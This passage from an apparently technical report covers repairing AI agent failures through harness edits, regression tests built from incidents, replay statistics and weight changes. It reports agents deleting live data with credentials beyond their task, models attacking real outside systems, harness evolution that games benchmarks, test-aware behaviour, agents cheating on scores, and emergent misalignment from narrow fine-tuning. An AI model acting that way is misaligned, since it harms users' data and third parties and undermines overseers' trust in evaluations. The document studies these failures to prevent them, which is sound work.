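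The edits also affected one another. An edit changed the result of a task 11% of the time when applied alone and 31% of the time when other edits were already in place. Testing each edit alone would have missed 89% of the cases where it had an effect in some combination. In 43% of the comparisons, an edit's measured effect switched between helpful and harmful depending on the order, although some of this must be chance because the researchers ran each combination only twice. A rule that makes no difference in the current harness may therefore start to matter after a later change.

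DAAF can't write a new edit, and few operators can do thousands of runs for five candidates. The failures were also unfinished customer-service tasks, and it is reasonable to leave the harness unchanged after a single failure of that kind. But a failure that destroys live data needs a fix even if it is rare.

Still, many failures don't need a new rule. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi handled 57 of the 118 failures in his log by correcting the affected document or record, without adding a rule or a check. Most of the failures were out-of-date documents or wrong facts, so correcting the text was often the obvious repair.

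### When a fix fits only the test

Some systems automate the whole process. A model reads an agent's failures, rewrites the agent's prompts, tools or code, and tests the new version. It repeats these steps, and the system keeps the version with the highest score. Researchers call this harness evolution.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether the improvements carry over to new tasks. They let a system improve a harness on 45 command-line tasks, chose the best version using 10 more, and tested it on another 34. Average success across three models was 63.2% with both the original harness and the new one. With only 34 tasks, the test could have missed a gain of a few points, but it showed no sign of a large one.

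Reliable feedback also mattered. In another experiment, the model revised the harness without knowing whether its attempts had passed, and GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Keeping the original harness and letting the model pick the best of five attempts raised the rate from 75.3% to 79.2%.

Long games were an exception. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness while playing raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5. But Wang and colleagues had it adapt the harness to each game separately and didn't try to produce one that would work on other games.

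Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, looked at where such gains come from. They divided each gain into three parts:

total gain = overfitting + extra computation + remainder

To measure overfitting, they disabled any shortcuts they could find in the new harness and recorded how far its score fell. To measure the effect of extra computation, they gave the original harness as much computation as the new one used, for example by letting it make more attempts. Only the gain that remained after subtracting both effects could be a real improvement. In the 21 experiments with a clear gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

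Some of the shortcuts were blatant. In a set of 35 multiple-choice mathematics questions, 21 had the same vaguely worded option, and it was correct every time. All three harness-evolution methods tested found this pattern and built it into the harness. In a simulated household, one method produced a 503-line program that completed every task without calling the language model it was supposed to help.

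Testing on new tasks doesn't always reveal the problem, because the new tasks can contain the same quirk. With one small model, the mathematics harness answered all 53 of the new questions that included the familiar option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. Choosing the best version on separate tasks helped in 10 of 16 experiments and made things worse in the other six. On software bugs, Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts in four of the five experiments with a clear gain, yet in two of those four the new harness did worse than the original on new tasks.

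A rule drawn from one incident can overfit in the same way, for example by relying on the volume's name or the wording of that day's request. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes three precautions: keeping the test tasks separate, adding tests of a completely different kind, and requiring each edit to work across several kinds of task at once. For an incident, the operator could hide some of the invented cases from the model that drafts the rule. It also helps if someone other than that model writes those cases, because a model that treats only "delete" commands as dangerous will probably leave overwriting out of both the rule and the test.

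## How do test cases show that a fix works and keep it working?

Replaying the incident with and without the fix shows whether the fix works, and rerunning the same case after every later change shows whether it still works. The hard parts are reproducing the incident faithfully and running the replay enough times, because a few clean runs prove very little.

### From the incident log to a regression case

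A test case starts with a copy of everything the agent was working with. For the PocketOS deletion, that means the staging project with its faulty credential, the unrelated file containing the token, the prompts and rule files, and the same versions of the model and the harness. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether one model can find and correct another's decisive mistake in a simulated retailer's back office. Before changing anything, its program repeats every recorded action and confirms that each result matches the original byte for byte.

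*From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes a system that uses a record of how an old program was set up to write a recipe for rebuilding it in a fresh container, a sealed-off software environment. Outdated components can make a test fail for reasons unrelated to the fault, so the system installs missing packages in the right versions. It never edits the program under test, because an edit could introduce the fix under investigation.

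Next, the operator replaces the live services. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live replay, which calls the real systems again, from a mock replay, which gives the agent the tool results recorded in the original run. A live replay produces different results because conditions have changed, and replaying a deletion would also repeat the damage. A mock replay is safe, but it only has results for calls the original agent made. If the fix makes the agent look up which environment uses the volume, there is no recorded result to give it. The operator then needs a working stand-in, such as a small imitation of Railway's API with an expendable volume.

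The copy must not be able to reach anything real. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

A stand-in can also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. An agent that finds a volume called "dummy-volume-1" and a database with three rows may be more or less careful than it would be with real customers' data. The copy therefore needs realistic names, dates and quantities of data. But the operator should remove only the hints that the copying introduced. The word "staging" has to stay, because PocketOS's agent really was working in staging and reportedly guessed that the deletion would affect nothing outside it.

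A test case should define failure by changes in the environment, not by wording in the transcript. In the PocketOS case, the agent fails if the live volume or its backups are missing at the end, whichever command removed them and whatever the agent reports. Canale and Soulis's checker works this way, comparing refunds, cancelled orders, stock levels and required emails with the expected result. They also confirmed on 720 generated tasks that a perfect solution passes and that doing nothing fails. The second check is especially important for safety incidents, because an agent that does nothing would pass a test that only checks whether the volume still exists. The PocketOS case should therefore also require the agent to finish the staging task, or to stop and ask where that is the right outcome.

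The operator then runs the case without the fix and confirms that the failure appears. The agent passed every run with Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's rule about log entries and every run without it, so those runs did not show that the rule helped. Once the failure is confirmed, the operator adds the fix and changes nothing else. Alternating runs with and without the fix helps because any change on the model provider's side then affects both.

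### When the failure doesn't reappear

Many agent failures are hard to reproduce. Canale and Soulis took 124 failures by small models and had the same model attempt each task twice more. In 78 cases, it failed at least once more. They then replayed each of those runs five times from just before the first irreversible action, such as a refund, and kept the 62 in which at most one replay succeeded. The other half of the original failures were too unstable to use. With a stronger model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, 210 attempts produced only three repeatable failures, and none met the replay criterion.

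If the test case doesn't reproduce the failure, the copy may be missing a detail, so it makes sense to start by comparing the full text the model received in each run, including rule files and tool results. The provider may also have changed the model. If everything matches, the failure may be rare, and the operator can run the case more times or start it closer to the bad decision. It can also help to vary a condition that the review identified, such as the urgency of Meiklejohn's request.

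If the failure still doesn't appear, the case can't show that a prompt patch or a memory entry works, however often the agent passes with the fix in place. The case can still test a guard, because the operator can send the guard the recorded request and confirm that it refuses. That is a good reason to use a guard or a narrower permission to fix a serious failure that can't be reproduced.

### How many clean runs are enough?

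As with pass^k, an agent that fails with probability p on each independent run has a (1 − p)^n chance of n clean runs in a row. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were any higher, n clean runs would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Clean runs, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
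| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

After three clean runs, the agent could still be failing more often than it succeeds. If one run fails, the operator needs 93 runs in total, rather than 59, to put the upper limit on the failure rate below 5%.

By Anthropic's account of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. At that rate, a fix that does nothing would still pass a three-run test about 49% of the time. It takes 13 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

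Comparing runs with and without a fix takes more runs than people tend to expect. Say the agent fails four of 20 runs without the fix and none of 20 with it. If the fix did nothing, all four failures would still fall in the runs without it about 5% of the time. The result suggests that the fix works, but I wouldn't rely on it to protect a production database.

Even 299 clean replays limit the failure rate only for the case that the agent ran, not for similar ones.

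### Starting just before the bad decision

For a failure that occurs once in a thousand sessions, an operator would spend nearly all of those 2,995 runs watching the agent do routine work. It helps to split the failure rate:

failure rate = share of sessions that reach the risky state × share of those that go wrong

Suppose that in the logs, one session in 100 reaches the risky state, and one in ten of those goes wrong. If the test starts in the risky state, 59 clean runs after the fix show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such sessions now go wrong, which puts the overall failure rate below 0.05%. These bounds hold only if the recorded lead-up is typical of how sessions reach that state.

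Anthropic used such replays to investigate the four incidents. An internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Whether a replayed run succeeds depends partly on the step it starts from. When Canale and Soulis restarted their 62 failed runs at a random step, with the agent's own original action, 27.7% succeeded without any correction. In one run, the agent recovered in none of five replays from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. The runs without the fix therefore have to start at the same step as the runs with it.

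Replay can also test a reviewer's explanation of a failure, provided the corrected run is compared with a replay of the original action. Canale and Soulis let 13 models each replace a single action in a failed run. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points more than replaying the original action did, but five of the 62 runs failed whichever model chose the replacement. GPT-6 Astra most often chose the step that the other models favoured but ranked only eighth at repairing runs, so agreement about where a run went wrong is weak evidence that a correction will work.

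A test that starts late in the transcript can't show whether the fix would have changed the agent's earlier steps. For example, a rule against using credentials from unrelated files might stop the agent before it opens the file containing the token, but the test begins with the token already in the context. Anthropic also cautions that a model may misbehave in these replays partly because it is continuing misbehaviour already in the transcript.

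The position of the fix also matters. Anthropic inserted a reminder about the task's scope into Mythos 5's transcript. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 40%, and without a reminder it never stopped. This is better evidence for well-timed reminders than the earlier studies provide, because the wording stayed the same. It also means that pasting a new rule in just before the risky action greatly overstates a rule-file entry's effectiveness. The test has to put the rule where the harness would put it, followed by the rest of the recorded session.

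A test case for a guard can start even later, after the model has made its request. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records each model reply, tool call and routing decision in a run. Its tests replay the recorded steps up to a chosen point and then run the changed code. In one of the paper's six incidents, a user asked for a trade of about $1,000, and the agent sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The test gives that recorded order to the new version of the trading tool and passes if the tool refuses it.

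All six tests failed with the old tools and passed with the guarded ones. If the tests had also replayed the tool's recorded result, the new code would never have run, so they could not have tested the fix. The researchers then made 192 small alterations to the guarded tools. The tests caught every alteration that let the recorded unsafe action through, but no test built from these recordings could detect 110 of the others, because each recording covers only one input.

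Because the model's replies are recorded, these tests take milliseconds and give the same result every time, so one run is enough. They don't measure how often a real model will make the dangerous request. Chawla and Koul also built the six short incidents themselves, using a simulated model.

### The incident, its variants and its harmless neighbours

Recurrence, coverage of similar failures and side effects each need their own set of cases: the incident itself, variants of it, and near-negative cases.

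*ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a method for building variants, which it calls sibling tasks. The method starts with an explanation of the failure, including the condition under which the error occurs. A model then builds new tasks that keep this condition but change the other details. For instance, a task to analyse a spreadsheet can become a database query, as long as the agent still has to save its result. The same agent attempts each sibling, and a model judges whether the same error recurred.

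For PocketOS, the condition might be that a credential fails while the agent can access a more powerful one. The variants could involve a different hosting company, a file store instead of a volume, or a command that overwrites data. If the unfixed agent handles all of them safely, the explanation was probably wrong or too narrow. *ProbeAgent* counts a sibling as a recurrence if the error appears in any attempt, so extra attempts raise the count. An operator comparing the agent with and without a fix should give both the same number of attempts.

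It is usually better to spread runs over many variants than to repeat a few. Fifty-nine clean runs of one variant put an upper bound on the failure rate for that variant alone, whereas one clean run on each of 59 variants bounds the average rate across variants of that kind, provided the 59 are a fair sample of what the agent will meet.

In a near-negative case, the agent passes by finishing the job, such as deleting an expendable staging volume at its owner's request. The test set also needs many of these cases, because a fix that interferes with none of 20 harmless tasks could still interfere with up to 14% of such tasks in use.

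### When the model recognises the test

Anthropic rebuilt the worst of its four incidents as a simulated exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might do less harm to targets they believed were real. A model that suspects a test might also behave better than usual, which would make a useless fix look effective.

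*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In the original incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, but they were real. An operator can reasonably count a failure against the fix even if the model recognised the test, while treating a pass in such a test as weak support.

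Operators can partly measure how realistic their test cases are. Souly et al. (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, checked whether models could distinguish the study's test transcripts from real deployment data, and none could do so reliably. An operator could run the same check on a mixture of replays and real sessions. Souly et al. still list models' awareness of being tested as a limitation of their work.

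### When a new fix breaks an old one

A regression case stays useful long after the fix is made, because later changes to the harness can undo the fix. *Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this harness-level forgetting. The model stays the same, but a new memory entry, skill or prompt makes the agent fail at something it used to do correctly. For example, a new memory entry can change what the agent retrieves for an older kind of request.

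Their system has a model propose changes to the harness and a separate evaluator decide whether to keep them. The evaluator holds a set of old cases, called anchors, that neither the agent nor the model proposing changes can see. It counts the losses:

D = number of anchors that the current harness solves and the changed harness fails

The evaluator accepts a change only if performance on current cases rises by at least a set amount, D is no higher than a limit b, and the output remains valid. Kang and colleagues varied b while DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked through four sets of reasoning questions in turn, with 80 anchors from each earlier set. They measured forgetting as the average drop from the best score on each earlier set to the final score on that set.

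| Anchors a change may break (b) | Final average accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.25% | 0.39 points |
| 1 | 63.46% | 1.22 points |
| 3 | 62.04% | 2.00 points |
| No limit | 60.13% | 3.45 points |

Forgetting rose steadily as the limit on broken anchors loosened. Even a limit of zero didn't eliminate forgetting, because the anchors are only a sample of what the agent used to do. Accuracy was highest with a limit of one, but the differences were only a few points, so that ranking is less certain.

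A strict limit can also block useful changes. With Qwen3.6-27B, a limit of zero cut forgetting from 7.87 points to 1.27, but it also lowered final accuracy from 66.15% to 62.00%, the same score the model got with no harness changes. In a simulated household, it cut forgetting from 10.94 points to 2.64 and lowered average success by about one point. Re-running old household tasks could have altered the environment, so a model judged each change from past records instead. An operator whose regression cases start from a fresh copy of the environment can re-run them without this problem.

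A harmless change can also exceed a zero limit by chance. If each of 80 old cases has a 1% chance of failing on any run, at least one will fail about 55% of the time. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore defines a regression as a statistically significant drop in quality. For a case built from a serious incident, the operator can keep the limit at zero but respond to a failure by running the case more times, with and without the change, to see whether the change raised the failure rate.

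Ordinary software tests don't catch this kind of damage. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 successive releases of the coding tool Qwen Code on 50 tasks without changing the model. Success rates did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. The project's automated checks all passed in every specific case of declining quality the researchers documented. Those checks tested the harness's code, but the declines came from how the harness and the model worked together. A narrow set of evaluations similarly missed the damage from Anthropic's word limits of April 2026.

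An Anthropic course on continuous evaluation recommends running the suite whenever the agent's configuration changes, including when someone swaps the model or rewrites a prompt, though Anthropic accepts that some teams will prefer a fixed schedule. The obvious reason is cost, since guard tests with recorded replies can run on every change, but cases that need hundreds of live runs may have to wait for a release. Anthropic also describes a product team that keeps its regression tests separate from the suite that measures overall quality. This makes sense for incidents, because one returning failure would barely change an average score.

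### Do teams that turn incidents into tests have fewer repeats?

There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares repeat incidents between teams that use such test cases and teams that don't. The nearest research, Pope and Sillito's *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026), examined what engineers changed after incidents, not whether the incidents came back. It followed up 477 incident reports from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and the 1,362 actions those reports proposed. Engineers completed most of the changes they had planned, but the median one took more than twice as long as other changes. About 30% of the proposed actions had no link to any task or code change.

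A test for each incident might not be enough. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes engineers at a large technology company who were frustrated that configuration changes kept triggering incidents, even though the company had fixed the specific faults. Regression tests built only from the original incidents could all have passed while configuration changes kept causing new ones.

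Anthropic has added tests based on its four incidents to its pre-release checks, and its newer models do better in the simulated version. It thinks changes in training probably explain such improvements, and better scores on a rebuilt incident don't show that incidents have become less frequent. An operator could collect more direct evidence by recording, for each new incident, whether an existing regression case should have caught it. If existing cases should have caught many of the new incidents, they are too unlike real use or run too seldom. If they should have caught hardly any, the variants are too narrow.

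## When is changing the model's weights the better fix?

Changing the weights is the better fix when a failure is common, easy to measure and hard to describe in a rule, such as a habit of agreeing with everything the user says, and when whoever is fixing it controls the training. It usually isn't the better fix for a single incident, such as a deleted database, because one example teaches a model very little and most operators use a model they can't alter. Even after retraining, a serious incident still requires a guard or a narrower permission.

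### Three ways to change the weights

The cheapest way is model editing, which changes a specific fact the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned that a hosting company keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, and the company has stopped doing so. The most common editing methods, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, treat certain layers of the model as a lookup table. An internal pattern for the subject, called the key, retrieves another pattern that leads to the answer, called the value. The editing program finds the layers that matter most for the fact and works out a value that would produce the correct answer. It then looks for the change Δ to the weights W that minimises

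λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ are the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ are those of the facts to preserve. The first term measures how badly the edited model gets the new facts wrong, and the second measures how much the edit disturbs the old ones. The two λs weight the two terms.

Fine-tuning, which costs more, continues the model's training on a chosen set of examples, often through a small adapter. With an adapter, the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts a much smaller set of added numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a typical adapter (of "rank" 32) has about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the matrix's 16.8 million.

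The most expensive way to change the weights is to correct the training data or the reward before the next training run. The reward is the score that determines which outputs reinforcement learning makes more likely. This can remove the cause of a failure, but only in models that the developer hasn't trained yet.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can edit its weights or add an adapter. An operator using a company's API can fine-tune a model only if the company offers that service, and OpenAI is closing its own. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. A fine-tuned model shuts down when its base model does. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January, so a fix trained into it at the start of that month will normally last less than two weeks.

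Only the developer can change the main training run. Operators without access to the agent's weights can still retrain a separate guard model, as in the jailbreak and gambling examples.

### Why one example is a poor training signal

Training on an example makes the desired response more likely, but it doesn't specify which feature of the situation made that response right. Suppose an operator writes a corrected version of the PocketOS session, in which the agent stops and asks for help when the credential fails, and trains a model on it. The model might learn to ask before deleting live data, but it might equally learn to ask whenever a credential fails, or to stop work whenever a task mentions staging. A written rule drawn from one incident has the same problem, but people can read and correct the rule, whereas they can't read what the model has learned from its weights.

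Training a model on harmful examples can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, but only when the prompt shares surface features with those examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

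### What repeated edits do to a model

Editing may not avoid this problem, even though it targets one fact, because edits can interfere with one another. According to *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), new edits can undo earlier ones, and the accumulated changes can make the whole model collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) traces the collapse to repeated edits, which gradually disrupt a small number of directions in the weight matrices that the model's general abilities depend on.

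Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits one at a time. With Llama 3 8B, two established methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, failed after 2,000 edits, and the model lost both the edited facts and its general language ability. Making all 10,000 edits together did not cause this. They therefore designed a method that updates the model after each edit but, in theory, reaches the same weights as making all the edits so far at once. They proved that the weights stay below a fixed size under this method, whereas methods that ignore earlier edits can let the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits.

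| Qwen3-8B with the new method | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer to the original question | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Gives the new answer to a rephrased question | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Keeps its old answer to unrelated questions | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Score on a general knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The new method largely solves collapse, though few operators would ever make thousands of edits. Accuracy on rephrased questions matters more after an incident, because an edit that works for one wording fails for another about half the time. That failure rate depends heavily on the facts being edited. On a second set of facts, the model answered 84.5% of rephrased questions correctly after 10,000 edits. The low scores on unrelated questions are harder to interpret, since some of the weakness may predate the edits.

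Editing also works only on facts, and most incidents involve a choice. PocketOS's agent reportedly guessed that deleting a volume would affect only staging. The model had no reason to have learned about that volume in training, so there was no stored fact to edit.

### When narrow training causes broad changes

Fine-tuning can affect behaviour unrelated to the training task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026), the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In one answer, it proposed that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

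Models vary enormously in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets, such as incorrect financial advice. They then tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, leaving out any question on the subject of the training. For each behaviour, they calculated

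shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The two newest models were the least affected, which is encouraging, but Qwen3.8-27B's result may be due to its unusual architecture, since the adapter left an important part of most layers untouched. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset. A replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found misalignment consistently across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open-weight models.

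Training also damaged other skills. All eight models gave fewer coherent answers afterwards, with a drop of 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. Ministral lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so some of its apparent misalignment may reflect lost ability.

These experiments deliberately trained models on bad examples, whereas an operator repairing an incident would use good ones. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same prompts with proper answers, misalignment barely rose. The danger is greater for an operator who trains on raw session logs, which may include the incident itself, or on unchecked corrections. Even harmless training data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, according to earlier studies that Domingues and colleagues cite.

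### Limiting the damage

Stopping training early is the simplest precaution. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes saving copies of each model throughout a short training run. On average, models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of seven cases (71%), stopping in time avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. That is a small sample, and Schreiber and Goldstein found one model in which early stopping only suppressed the problem.

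*BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies a few internal features that control the misaligned behaviour and limits how much training strengthens them. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without reducing task performance, but the misalignment came back when training continued for long enough.

Some remedies mainly hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt told it to format its answer as Python code.

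Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 of them, the rate was 0.41% with the coding prompt and close to zero without it. The researchers also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples so that the bad behaviour looks like something the user asked for. It reduced misalignment on ordinary questions, but the behaviour could return with prompts similar to the added instruction and, in some cases, with prompts that meant the opposite.

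A retrained model can pass a general safety test and still misbehave in the setting where the operator plans to use it. The test cases should include prompts that closely resemble the training examples, with the same tools, file names and formatting.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a failure that needed a change in training. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem serious at the time, but mentions rose again with GPT-5.4.

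ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy", whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other ChatGPT responses.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned these creatures with outputs that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

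Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI believes a feedback loop made this worse. The model produced more goblins, some of its outputs became training examples, and training on those made goblins even more likely. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

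OpenAI responded in three ways, and each reached a different set of models:

- In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses, but this did nothing about the habit the model had already learned outside that personality. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.
- It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. This addressed the cause, but only for later models, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.
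- It added an instruction to Codex's prompt for GPT-5.5. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* and Willison (2026) both quote it. It bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query."

The instruction could take effect at once, but only where the harness loads it. A developer using GPT-5.5 with a different prompt would still get the model's tendency to mention goblins. OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex with the goblin instructions removed, which shows how easy a prompt patch is to undo. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the instruction worked or how often later models mention goblins.

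Like a guard, the data filter had to avoid blocking legitimate cases. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" in the training data were legitimate, so a filter that removed every example mentioning an animal would have thrown away good data.

Training was a good way to fix the goblin habit because the habit was widespread, easy to count and almost harmless. OpenAI could compare many responses and wait for a new model, whereas an operator who has just lost a database has one example and needs a fix right away.

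### What training can achieve when the failure is measurable

Training works well when researchers can measure a failure in several ways. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open-weight models. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip.

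For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them. The system also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents for testing.

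On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked on a single benchmark, the results did not generalise. An operator who trains a model to pass a replay of one incident should expect that fix not to generalise either.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people submitted ideas for, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people couldn't. Each of the agents' results was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

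In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Its training used about 2,400 examples, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands used in some published training programmes, but far more than one incident can supply.

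The researchers found and excluded 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 attempts. Most involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers caution that they didn't test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, and that the training may have harmed abilities they didn't measure.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research can look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This is most likely where success is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues avoided much of that difficulty by choosing failures that already had benchmarks. After an unusual incident, someone has to build the benchmark first, and the variants and near-negative cases from the regression tests would be a good start.

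### Choosing between the weights and the harness

| Fix | Undoing it | Inspecting it | Cost | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to one fact | Restore a saved copy of the weights | Test the model | Low, for those with access to the weights | Lost |
| Adapter | Remove the adapter | Read the examples, but test the model for side effects | Examples, computing time and a new evaluation | Lost, so someone has to train it again |
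| Next training run | Return to an older model or train again | The developer can read the data and rewards, but has to test their effects | Highest | Can carry over if the developer keeps the corrected data and reward |
| Text in the harness | Delete the text | Read it, then test whether the model follows it | Low to write, but it takes up context | Still loads, but the new model may respond differently |
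| Guard in code | Switch it off | Read the code | Writing, testing and false alarms | Still checks the same actions |

For most operators, changing the harness is the better choice on all four counts. Its main disadvantage is that it can't reliably fix every kind of fault. For example, a guard can't detect flattery, and a prompt instruction against it may not work. If the same fault appears across many tasks despite clear instructions, that is a good reason to train the model, or to send the developer a test case that reproduces the fault if the operator can't train it.

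Training can also make fixes in the harness work better, as it did for the small model that learned to follow timed reminders. Training a model to follow reminders in general may be more useful than training it on one incident, because the operator can then write, test and remove each reminder without further training.

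## How long does a fix last, and when should it be removed?

A fix is useful for as long as the failure would return without it. A model upgrade can make a fix unnecessary without anyone noticing, because the agent avoids the mistake either way. To find out whether a fix is still needed, an operator has to remove it in a test copy and check whether the failure returns. Few operators do this, so old fixes accumulate.

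### Six weeks of recorded failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi uses three agent tools to manage his job applications, language study and paperwork in one repository. For six weeks from 4 September 2026, he logged every repeatable failure along with its fix, and his record of what happened after each fix is unusually complete.

Of 118 failures, 39 recurred, 8 did not, and the outcome of the other 71 is unknown. For 53 of those 71, the study ended less than a week after the fix. For the other 18, the records contained no evidence of whether the failure recurred.

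Between 33% and 93% of the failures in the log recurred, depending on how many of the unknown cases did. Leaving out the unknown cases gives 83% (39 of 47), but that figure is misleading because a single repeat counted as a recurrence, while a failure had to stay away for at least seven days to count as gone. A recurrence also meant another failure of the same kind, which could be a different mistake. For nearly half of the failures, the fix only corrected a document and added no rule or check to prevent another failure.

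The largest group, 48 failures, was out-of-date documentation. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found 35 of these in two audits of the whole repository on a single day. On 24 September he had added a check for files that must change together. Then the listed counts of skills and scripts went out of date, and he added checks for those on 3 October. References to scripts he had retired came next, and he dealt with them on 9 October. Each check removed the pattern it was written for, but a different kind of outdated statement appeared within one to nine days.

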